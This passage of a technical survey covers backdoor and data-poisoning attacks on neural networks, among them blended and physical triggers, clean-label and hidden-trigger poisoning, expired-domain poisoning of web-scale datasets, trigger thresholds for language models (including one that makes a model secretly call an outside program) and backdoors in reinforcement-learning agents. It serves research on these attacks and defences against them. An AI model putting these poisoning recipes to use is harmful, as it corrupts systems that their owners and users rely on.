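Chen and colleagues report this as an observation, but it may follow from the formula. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, which for a blended image is α(w·k) + (1 − α)(w·x). If training has given the neuron weights w that respond to the pattern, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the pattern's contribution by 2.5 and reduces the face's contribution by more than a third. This account is rough because later layers are not linear, but it fits the result at α = 1, where the input is the pattern alone and the network always gave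 the target label.

The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, which someone may inspect, and make it stronger during use, when perhaps nobody is looking. Some patterns must be fainter than others to go unnoticed. People can easily see a Hello Kitty picture blended in at a ratio of α = 0.2, where it looks like a watermark, but random noise at the same ratio is hard to notice. When the attacker blended the Hello Kitty picture into 115 training images at a ratio of only 0.02 and then used it at 0.2, the attack succeeded on 83% of faces.

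### Glasses, on the screen and on real faces

An intruder at a door can't blend a pattern into the camera's image but can wear an accessory, so Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, adding 57 images (a poisoning rate of 0.0095%) gave a success rate of about 90%. The paper's headline figure of "around 50" images would be a rate of 0.0083%.

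They then made the glasses faint in training (α = 0.2) and opaque in use. The purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time with 57 added images. Black-framed reading glasses did much worse, probably because thin frames change less of the face than sunglasses do. The large version succeeded on 7% of faces with 57 added images, and the medium version on 22% with 115. With 577, every pair succeeded more than 90% of the time.

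For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, once in real sunglasses and once in real reading glasses. To test each person, they poisoned the training set with 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. The attack needed both kinds of image. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached a 100% success rate after 40 added images, but the other three did not reach it even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable. After 80 added images, they worked for everyone from at least one of the five angles, which can mean a success rate of only 20%. An intruder couldn't count on getting in at the first attempt, but would have a better chance if the door allowed several.

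Starting from a clean pretrained network protected against some triggers more than others. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a larger face-recognition model, on the poisoned data. The attack now needed 1,154 images to reach 95% with the faint purple sunglasses, but only 11 to reach 99.9% with the random noise pattern.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

All these attacks use wrong labels, so anyone who checks the images labelled as Louisa Baileche will find other people among them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images can be found. They put 100 mislabelled images with a trigger among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ranked the whole set by the loss of a classifier trained on just 1,024 clean images. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random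 sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

An attacker can avoid wrong labels by stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, which is called a clean-label attack, but this hardly works. The BadNets method needs only about 75 stamped images on CIFAR-10, or 0.15% of the training set, when the images are mislabeled. When Tsipras and colleagues kept the labels correct, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even though they stamped up to 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class.

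The difference comes from the loss function. The usual loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. Each training step raises the score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. A bird labelled "bird" soon reaches, say, p = 0.99, so 1 − p is 0.01 whether or not the image has a trigger in the corner. The network can recognise the bird by its beak and wings, so learning the trigger would reduce the loss very little. A truck stamped with the trigger and labelled "bird" might start at p = 0.01, where 1 − p is 0.99, and the trigger distinguishes it from the trucks labelled "truck".

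Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the correctly labelled images harder for a network to recognise, while a person could still see that the label was right. They did this in two ways before stamping the trigger on:

- They used a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. They found the numbers that reproduce a bird and those that reproduce an image of another class, and generated an image a fifth of the way from the first to the second.
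- They computed an adversarial example. Within a fixed distance ε of the original image, they looked for the version on which a separately trained classifier had the highest loss. Their ε of 300 sounds large, but spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it comes to about 5 steps of brightness out of 255.

The adversarial version worked better, succeeding more than half the time for half of the classes with 75 poisoned images. Tsipras and colleagues then made the conspicuous black-and-white trigger fainter, so that it changed the pixels underneath by only 16 steps. They also repeated it in all four corners, because training programs commonly crop and flip images at random, which made a trigger in one corner useless. This version needed about 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set. As with Chen and colleagues' patterns, the attacker could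 use a stronger trigger after training. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast one succeeded essentially every time.

Tsipras and colleagues found direct evidence that the network relies on the trigger. Its loss on the poisoned training images was low throughout training, but high when they removed the trigger from the same images. In the most extreme run, they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, and the network could not recognise that class without the trigger.

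However, making the images as unrecognisable as possible does not work. A little random noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that when an image has no clear features left, the network can fit the label with only a weak link to the trigger, which the clear features of a real photograph then outweigh. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them.

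This attacker knows more than Chen and colleagues' insider, because the main experiments assume knowledge of the victim's architecture and access to similar data. The attack was weaker with a different architecture and dataset, but still much better than plain stamping. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) found that the attack may fail on high-resolution images. *Narcissus* (2022) needs only some typical examples of the target class and succeeds when 0.05% of the training images are poisoned, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10.

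### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A careful inspector might still notice the same faint pattern in hundreds of bird pictures. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left it out of the training data altogether. They assumed that the victim downloads a pretrained network, keeps most of its layers and retrains the last one. Write f(x) for what the fixed layers compute from an image x. The attacker takes an image t of the target class and an image s̃ of another class with the trigger pasted on, and searches for a poisoned image z:

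z = arg min ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within 16 steps of t

The image z looks like t to a person, and its label is correct. The last layer receives only f(z), which is close to the value of f for the image with the trigger. Training the last layer to give z its correct label therefore also trains it to give that label to triggered images, even though the victim has never had a triggered image.

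Saha and colleagues tested an attack that hides the trigger in the poisoned training images, using pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The victim had 800 clean images of each category, and the attacker added 100 poisoned ones, about 6% of the total. The retrained network classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly. When the trigger, a small coloured square covering 1.8% of the picture, appeared on images of the source category, accuracy fell to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a network without the backdoor. The BadNets method, which uses a visible trigger and wrong labels, lowered accuracy to 42.4% with the same number of images, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective in this setting.

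The attack depends on f not changing after the attacker computes the poison. In a version aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three. The attack was also weaker when the trigger had to work on many kinds of image. With 20 categories and source images from any of the 19 non-target categories, the success rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

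A victim who trains a network from scratch has no fixed f to aim at. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, solved this by working on the training steps themselves. Let g_adv be the gradient the attacker would like the victim to follow, computed from triggered source images with the target label. The victim will never see those images. Let g_train be the gradient the victim will actually get from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

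A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

A is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The closer A is to 0, the more each training step on the poisoned images also trains the classifier to respond to the backdoor trigger.

The attacker can't see the victim's network, so Souri and colleagues trained a substitute. They chose the target-class images with the largest gradients and adjusted them over 250 steps, retraining the substitute several times along the way so that it resembled a network that had already learned some of the poison. No pixel changed by more than 16 intensity levels. On CIFAR-10, the victim gave the target label to 25% of triggered source images with 50 poisoned images, 50% with 100, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with 500 poisoned images and 92.3% with none. In these runs, the substitute had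 the same architecture as the victim, and the trigger only had to make the victim mistake one chosen class for another.

### Why so few images are enough

A trigger is unusually easy to learn because it looks nearly the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. Birds, by contrast, differ in colour, size and pose, and no single feature identifies all of them. Training on poisoned images therefore pushes the same weights in the same direction, while training on clean images, which don't contain the trigger, mostly changes these weights little. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that networks generally learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones, though some clean images end up with an equally low loss.

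The network must also be able to learn the backdoor rule alongside the real one. A linear classifier of handwritten digits can do so through a corner pixel that is always dark in clean images, because the weight on that pixel doesn't affect its answers on clean digits.

Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They defined the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1. For a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs, this capacity is at least d − s when the ordinary inputs vary in only s directions.

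They prove two things about a learner that has to sort inputs into two classes. If the memorization capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, then some trigger gives a successful backdoor. If it is zero, none does. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(1/ε) · (VC + log(1/δ))

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. A victim who collects more clean data makes the poisoning rate smaller, but the attack still works.

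The proof assumes that some model in the class labels everything correctly, that the learner picks a model with the fewest possible training errors, that the trigger does not change the true class, and that the attacker's examples have wrong labels. The last assumption excludes clean-label attacks. The proof also doesn't predict that 57 or 75 images are enough, because the VC dimension of a modern network is so large that the formula would give a far higher number. It does establish that spare capacity is the decisive condition in this setting.

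They also show that for linear classifiers with enough unused directions and a clear gap between the two classes, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, even if the attacker doesn't know what the data look like, as Chen and colleagues assumed. For some other problems, the memorization capacity is zero. This happens, for example, when the classifier can only draw a straight boundary through the origin and ordinary data fill the whole space around it, because any change to the boundary would cause mistakes on ordinary inputs.

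### A trigger or just a feature?

If a trigger is just a feature that predicts a label well, it resembles the features the network is supposed to learn. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell the two apart without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. A cat in a hat is odd but possible, and it is unclear why a detector should flag it. ImageNet also contains such triggers without any attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a network label it "tennis ball".

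Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with these examples but do not prove in general that detection is impossible. They do prove a positive result under two assumptions. They define a feature's strength as how much the network's output on images with that feature improves, on average, when one more such image is added to the training set. If k training images have the feature and g(k) is the average output, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k).

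The main assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in equally many images. The other is that a linear formula predicts well how the network's output depends on which images are in the training set. If both hold and the margin is large enough compared with the formula's error, the set of poisoned images is the only solution to a certain optimisation problem, so a defender can in principle find it.

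To check the assumptions, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each network on a random part of the data. The trigger was the strongest feature in seven of the eight versions. In the other, 5% of the images were poisoned, and a random half of the data already contained so many of them that more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this. To break the main assumption permanently, an attack would have to use a trigger weaker than some natural feature, but they point out that the natural feature would then be the better trigger.

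### Getting images into a web-scale dataset

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned images directly into the training set. An insider could do that, but an outsider would need another way to add images. Many modern image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to poison such collections. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve a different picture at the old address.

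At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for at most $60 a year. Even a new dataset is exposed. Collecting the list of image links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had already expired when it came out, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

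The cost per image rises as the attacker poisons a larger share of the dataset, because the attacker buys the domain names with the most images per dollar first. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an estimate of $10 to poison 0.01% of a dataset and $10,000 to poison 0.1%, and describes the 5 to 10% rates used in some experiments as unrealistic at this scale.

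An attacker who buys a web domain in a dataset's list of image addresses controls the images there but not their captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose addresses whose captions already named the label they wanted. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with captions. In 60% of attempts, the model gave the chosen wrong label to one particular image. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, so it doesn't show that the method can plant a backdoor, but an attacker could presumably pair images containing a trigger with the same captions.

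Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched two datasets for domain names that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the check they recommended, which uses a hash of each image to detect whether it has changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as photographs that a website has resized. Three large datasets released later in 2023 did not include hashes.

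### Does the number matter, or the share?

An attacker with $60 can add tens of thousands of images to a dataset of 400 million, but these make up only one in 10,000 of its images. Whether this is a lot of poison depends on whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset determines if the backdoor works.

Manoj and Blum's theorem suggests that the number of poisoned images matters, rather than their share of the training data. Most of the image experiments can't settle this because they keep the clean data fixed, so the number and the share rise together. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both pictures and text, has the same limitation. Image triggers that did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% worked consistently at about 5%, but the test does not separate the effect of the higher rate from that of the larger number of images. One of Saha and colleagues'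 results suggests that the amount of clean data may matter too. With 400 poisoned images and a single source category, their attack succeeded 69% of the time against a classifier with 20 categories and 36% against one with 1,000. The second classifier had far more clean images but also a harder task, and either could explain the lower success rate.

Experiments with language models have separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The larger models had trained on much more clean text, so the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked equally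 well on both. If image models behave the same way, a larger dataset would not protect against poisoning, and it may even help the attacker because it contains more expired web addresses that the attacker can buy.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data independently in 161 training runs, fine-tuning a language model of 4 billion parameters so that a trigger made it call an outside program without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, it depended on the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training. The threshold is several times higher than the 250 documents of the earlier study and far above Chen and colleagues' five photographs, so no single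 number holds for every task. The share still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Clean examples taught the model to leave out the hidden behaviour when the trigger was absent, but this failed if poisoned examples outnumbered them.

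## What the standard threat model assumes about the trigger

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the trigger is a pattern that the attacker chose in advance and added to an image. The BadNets definition allows any property P(x) of an input, but this narrower version became standard through the experiments and through later definitions modelled on them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) gives a typical definition, with the example of a network that recognises horses, dogs and cats but labels any picture containing a golden star as "dog".

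This single-trigger threat model contains seven assumptions:

1. There is one trigger, and the attacker fixes it before training. Choosing the pattern is the first step of the BadNets recipe.
2. The trigger lies wholly within one input. The function P takes one image and returns 1 or 0, so an earlier image cannot be part of the trigger.
3. The trigger is the same for every image. In the BadNets stamping formula, neither the mask nor the pattern depends on the image. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) calls such triggers universal and notes that most conventional attacks use them.
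4. Clean data never contain the trigger. This comes from the digit experiments, in which Gu and colleagues made sure that no clean image had a bright pixel in the corner.
5. The attacker inserts the trigger while the model is in use. In Guo and colleagues' description, the malicious behaviour occurs only when the attacker decides to activate it.
6. The trigger leads to one target label or to a fixed relabelling, such as the BadNets all-to-all attack, which turns each digit i into i + 1.
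7. The trigger's effect ends with the input that contains it. The definitions don't spell this out, but it follows from treating the classifier as a function that takes one image and returns one label.

If clean data never contain the trigger, someone has to insert it. The converse is not true, since an attacker can put on sunglasses as a trigger even though many other people wear them.

### A trigger computed from the network

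*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on networks that someone else has already trained and published. The attacker downloads a network, alters it and republishes it, without having any of the original training images.

Under these conditions, a trigger chosen in advance worked badly. In one attempt, the researchers retrained a face-recognition network on stamped photographs from a different public collection. The network then gave the target label to 99% of stamped photographs from that collection, but only 36% of those from the original dataset. The researchers explain that such retraining changes the weights too little to override what the network has already learned about familiar faces.

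They got better results by computing the trigger from the network itself:

1. Choose a mask, which sets the trigger's shape and position. One of theirs had the shape of the Apple logo.
2. In a middle layer, pick a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights.
3. Adjust the pixels inside the mask, step by step, to make the neuron's output f approach a high value v. The quantity to minimise is (v − f)².
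4. Make substitutes for the missing training images. For each person the network can recognise, start from an average face and adjust its pixels until the network names that person with high confidence.
5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute image appears once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label.

In one case, the third step raised a neuron's output from 0 to 107. Retraining then only has to link a neuron that already responds strongly to the trigger to the target label. When Liu and colleagues instead picked a neuron at random, adjusting the pixels left its output at 0, and the attack succeeded on 47.4% of stamped faces from the original dataset, compared with 91.6% for the well-connected neuron.

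With the logo-shaped trigger covering 7% of the picture, the network gave the target label for 95.5% of stamped faces from the original dataset and for all stamped faces from another dataset. Its accuracy on clean faces fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. Fainter triggers worked less often. On the original faces, an opaque trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time and one that was 70% transparent succeeded 36.2% of the time. The paper describes the whole attack as taking less than a day even for a complex network, but its timing table lists 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days, just to make the substitute faces on a laptop.

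This attack still uses one trigger that works on any face, but the attacker controls only its shape and position and cannot know its pixels until they are computed from a trained network. Defenders have since used a similar search to look for backdoors. One method in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) isolates suspicious neurons and computes an input that activates them to reconstruct the trigger.

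### Which attack came first

Researchers disagree about whether this attack or BadNets came first. Ashcraft and colleagues say the work of Liu and colleagues came earlier, but they date BadNets to 2019, when its journal version appeared. In a footnote to that version, Gu and colleagues mention a four-page preliminary paper at a 2017 workshop. Liu and colleagues published their paper as a Purdue University technical report in 2017 and then at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2018. Purdue's catalogue gives no month for the report, so these dates don't show which attack came first.

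Accounts differ on which backdoor attacks came first. *SoK* names BadNets and Chen and colleagues' blended patterns, both from 2017, while Guo and colleagues list four works from that year. The use of "trojan" for neural networks is older. Liu and colleagues cite Geigel's 2013 article *Neural network trojan*, about a network trained to output hidden malicious commands, such as one that deletes a computer's files.

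### Bending the image slightly

Stickers, blended patterns and computed logos add something to the picture. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) instead slightly warped the picture itself, reasoning that people easily notice something that doesn't belong but are bad at noticing small distortions.

In a warping attack, the trigger is a field M that gives every position in the image a small displacement. The new brightness at a position is the old brightness at the displaced position, or a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels if that position falls between pixels. For example, if the displacement is half a pixel to the right and the two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 140, the new value is 120. Where neighbouring pixels are equal, as in a patch of even sky, the same displacement changes nothing.

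To make M, the attacker draws random displacements for a four-by-four grid of points, scales them to an average of half a pixel along each axis, and interpolates smoothly between them. The attacker does this once and uses the same field for all images, during and after training.

Ordinary poisoning with warped images gave high attack success rates, but the networks responded to fine traces that resampling left in the pixels rather than to the warp itself, and an existing detector flagged them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added correctly labeled training images warped by the trigger warp plus random displacements. In the final recipe, on average 10% of the images have the exact warp and the target label, 20% have a disturbed warp and the correct label, and 70% are unaltered. To fit all three groups, the network has to distinguish the trigger warp from similar ones.

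On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and gave the target label for 99.55% of images with the exact warp. It still classified 93.55% of images with other warps correctly. The warp is much harder to see than a sticker. People asked to tell altered images from originals mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger. They also mistook 17.4% of clean images for altered ones. Overall, they were wrong 28% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the warp is not invisible.

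WaNet keeps all seven assumptions. To preserve the one about clean data, Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler transformations such as changes of perspective, because an ordinary photograph from another viewpoint can look the same. But they gave up the idea that a trigger is a patch, which most detectors relied on at the time. Colour filters like those on Instagram also change the whole image, but Cheng, Liu and colleagues count them among the simple triggers that newer detectors can find, in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*.

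### A different trigger for every image

A universal trigger makes a backdoor easier to detect. A defender with a few clean images can search for a single pattern that makes the classifier give them all the same label, then paste it onto other images to confirm the finding. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) identifies the universal trigger as the weak point of existing attacks and proposes an attack that doesn't use one.

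Their attacker trains a second network, the generator g, which takes an image x and returns a pattern g(x) made for that image. The pattern must work on x and fail on other images. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together on three kinds of example, in these average proportions:

- 80% are clean images with their correct labels.
- 10% are images with their own pattern and the target label.
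- 10% are images with a pattern made for a different image and their correct labels.

The generator could still take a shortcut and produce almost the same pattern every time. To prevent this, the loss for each pair of images x and x′ includes the term

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. If two different images get nearly identical patterns, the denominator is close to zero and the loss is very large. According to Nguyen and Tran, without this term the generator settles on one pattern for all images, which is an ordinary backdoor again.

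On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.32% of test images when each carried the pattern made for it, although the classifier had seen neither the images nor the patterns before. A pattern made for a different image did far less harm, lowering accuracy from 94.65% on clean images to 88.16%. On German traffic signs, such mismatched patterns lowered accuracy from 99.27% to 96.80%.

The trigger here is a match between the pattern and the rest of the picture, so a defender cannot cut the pattern out and test it on other images. It still fits Gu and colleagues' definition, because P(x) can depend on the whole image. But the attack is harder to carry out during use. An attacker can print a yellow square in advance, but can only make a pattern that depends on the exact image once that image exists, so this form of the attack requires access to the image file between the camera and the classifier.

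Source-specific attacks get some of the same benefit. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes them as using one pattern in all triggered images but changing the label only for images of a chosen class. A sticker might turn stop signs into speed-limit signs and have no effect on warning signs. A defender who guessed the right sticker but tried it only on warning signs would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

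### Objects and features that are already there

Chen and colleagues used glasses to show that an attacker can wear the trigger. Later researchers tried stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such objects can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

The term "semantic trigger" is used for a natural attribute or accessory, such as glasses, but eyeglass frames are also discussed as patches. The two categories overlap because the glasses can be a picture pasted onto a face or a real object in a photograph. Some attackers imitate natural effects. One attack disguises the trigger as a reflection, but in Nguyen and Tran's test, people mistook only 2.3% of those images for clean ones.

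The assumption that clean data never contain the trigger fails when the trigger is a real object, and this can expose the attacker. Let q be the share of clean test images that happen to contain the trigger, and s the attack success rate. Clean accuracy falls by about q · s if the network would otherwise have classified those images correctly and few of them belong to the target class. For example, suppose the trigger is a pair of ordinary sunglasses, which appear in 5% of the owner's test photographs, and the attack works 90% of the time. Accuracy then falls by 4.5 percentage points, which the owner may well notice. If the sunglasses instead have an unusual design that appears in one photograph in a thousand, accuracy falls by 0.09 points.

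A common object is also harder to turn into a trigger by poisoning. If the training set already contains 5,000 correctly labeled photographs of people in sunglasses, 57 poisoned ones make up only about 1% of the sunglasses photographs. The other 99% train the network to identify people regardless of sunglasses. An attacker would therefore do better with a plausible but rare object, or a rare combination of common ones.

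An attacker may not need to alter the input if the trigger occurs naturally in the data the model receives. Ashcraft and colleagues call such a trigger in-distribution, and any other trigger out-of-distribution. They say an attacker has to insert an out-of-distribution trigger between the sensor and the network. They consider in-distribution triggers the greater threat because they are easier to activate. The Post-it note falls between the two, since it was missing from the clean training photographs but any camera can record one.

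Natural triggers also weaken the assumption that the attacker inserts the trigger. A passer-by wearing sunglasses that match the trigger would activate the backdoor without knowing it existed. In the physical tests with glasses and Post-it notes, the researchers arranged for the object to be present, so those tests don't measure how often a trigger would appear by chance.

### Several triggers and several targets

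One model can also contain several backdoors. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), the attacker has a set of triggers t₁, t₂, …, each with its own target label ℓᵢ, and can place them at different positions. In the face-recognition door example, one sticker could make the model identify its wearer as the director and another as the night guard, and neither sticker would have to be in an exact spot.

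This drops both the assumption of a single trigger and the assumption of a single target. The label now depends on which trigger is present, so no fixed relabelling of the images describes the attack. Moving the trigger and varying its pattern also makes the backdoor harder to detect. Nguyen and Tran objected that although the attacker can vary these triggers, they are still universal in the sense that they do not depend on the image they are applied to.

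*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) goes further by not fixing the target class in advance. The attacker generates a pattern for whichever class they want. In object detection, the attacker may want the detector to miss an object completely rather than give it a particular label, as in the sticker attacks that Abbasi and colleagues describe.

Recent work also describes backdoors that do not come from training. In ONEFLIP, a 2025 attack, the attacker plants a backdoor by changing a single bit of a model's stored weights while the model is in use. The attacker would not have to choose a trigger before training, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the backdoor.

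Defence researchers have been slow to test against these variations. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers published since 2018 and found that most used simple, visible patches in their tests and rarely considered triggers that are hard to see. The review's own experiments include WaNet, but no attack with a different trigger for each image. Most of the success reported in this literature is therefore against triggers much like the yellow square.

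### What every image attack keeps

An image classifier processes each image separately, so even a complicated trigger has to fit within one image and can affect only that image's classification. A video classifier takes a clip as input, so a trigger could extend over several frames. But if it classifies each clip separately, a trigger in one clip can't affect how it classifies the next.

This is true of the network but not necessarily of the machine that uses it. Liu and colleagues also attacked a network that steers a car in a simulator, turning each camera image into a steering angle between −1 and 1. The trigger was a roadside billboard with a special image, placed in several locations. They retrained the network to steer slightly to the right when the billboard was in view. After retraining, its squared steering error was still 0.018 without the billboard but rose to 0.393 with the billboard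 in view.

In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, the car turned right at the billboard and eventually left the track. Each steering angle depended only on the current image, but each turn moved the car, so the next image showed a different part of the road. They observe that one wrong decision can lead to a sequence of abnormal behaviour. They report the steering error and show one such run, but do not count how often the car left the track.

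The table compares the image attacks with the seven assumptions, considering only the classifier. "Partly" means the attack weakens the assumption or drops only part of it.

| Assumption | Computed from neurons | Warping | Different for each image | Natural object or feature | Several triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One trigger, fixed before training | Partly | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
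| 2. Within one input | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Same for every image | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Never in clean data | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| 5. Inserted by the attacker | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly | Kept |
| 6. One target or fixed relabelling | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 7. Effect ends with the input | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

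## How an agent is trained to obey a trigger

Liu and colleagues could poison their steering network much as others had poisoned image classifiers, because each training image was labelled with a steering angle that they could change. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high returns. To make it obey a trigger, an attacker has to make the target action appear to yield high returns whenever the trigger is present.

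### Why stamping and relabelling is not enough

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of the BadNets attack would be to stamp a pattern on some observations and replace the high rewards that followed with low ones. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, point out that this only discourages the action the agent took. It doesn't push the policy towards a specific alternative, the way a changed label pushes a classifier towards a specific class.

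The agent also generates its own training data. A classifier trains on the same images whatever it has learned, but an agent's policy determines which situations it encounters and which actions it tries. If the agent never tries the target action while the trigger is present, the attacker cannot reward that choice.

Even rewarding the action the attacker wants may not be enough, because the training algorithm evaluates an action by the whole return that follows it. On the grid with lava, an agent that steps forward at the wrong moment never collects the reward for reaching the goal, so the bonus for that step would have to be larger than the reward it loses.

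### TrojDRL

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. The attack targeted agents learning to play six Atari video games, and the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen.

These agents learned with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s. Write Q(s, a) for the return after taking action a in state s. The difference is called the advantage:

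A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The attacker therefore needs the target action to have a large advantage in states with the patch. In the strongest version of the attack, Kiourti and colleagues did the following during training:

1. At regular intervals, stamp the patch on the state that the environment sends to the agent.
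2. In half of the stamped states, replace the agent's action with the target action. In the other half, replace it with some other action.
3. Set the reward to +1 after the target action and to −1 after any other.
4. Let the algorithm update both networks as usual.

The attack needs the stamped states with other actions because they give the target action a positive advantage. If every stamped state came with the target action and a reward of +1, the critic would soon value stamped states at 1 (ignoring later rewards), and the advantage of the target action would be 1 − 1 = 0. When half the stamped states come with other actions and a reward of −1, the average reward is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1.

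Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong one is an outside firm that trains the agent for the victim and can change states, actions and rewards. The weak one has built or tampered with the training environment and can change only states and rewards. Because it can't force an action, it has to wait until the agent happens to choose the target action in a state stamped with the trigger. Neither attacker changes the network's architecture or the learning algorithm, and both keep rewards between −1 and 1, the normal range in these experiments.

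They also tried an untargeted attack, meant to make the agent play badly when the patch appears. The attacker replaces the action in each stamped state with a random one and always gives a reward of +1. No action then has an advantage, so the policy spreads its choices across all of them. This attack needed more stamped states than the targeted one.

For the targeted attack, stamping 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) was enough. The resulting agents took the target action in 99 to 100% of states with the patch. Although the share was small, 20,000 is far more than the 75 stamped images that were enough on CIFAR-10, so agents are not obviously easier to poison than classifiers. Attacks with smaller patches required more stamped states.

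To measure the damage in Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, Kiourti and colleagues started at a random point in the game and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The table gives the averages.

| Agent | Patch in every state | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, targeted | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, targeted | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |
| Honest | 723 | 613 |

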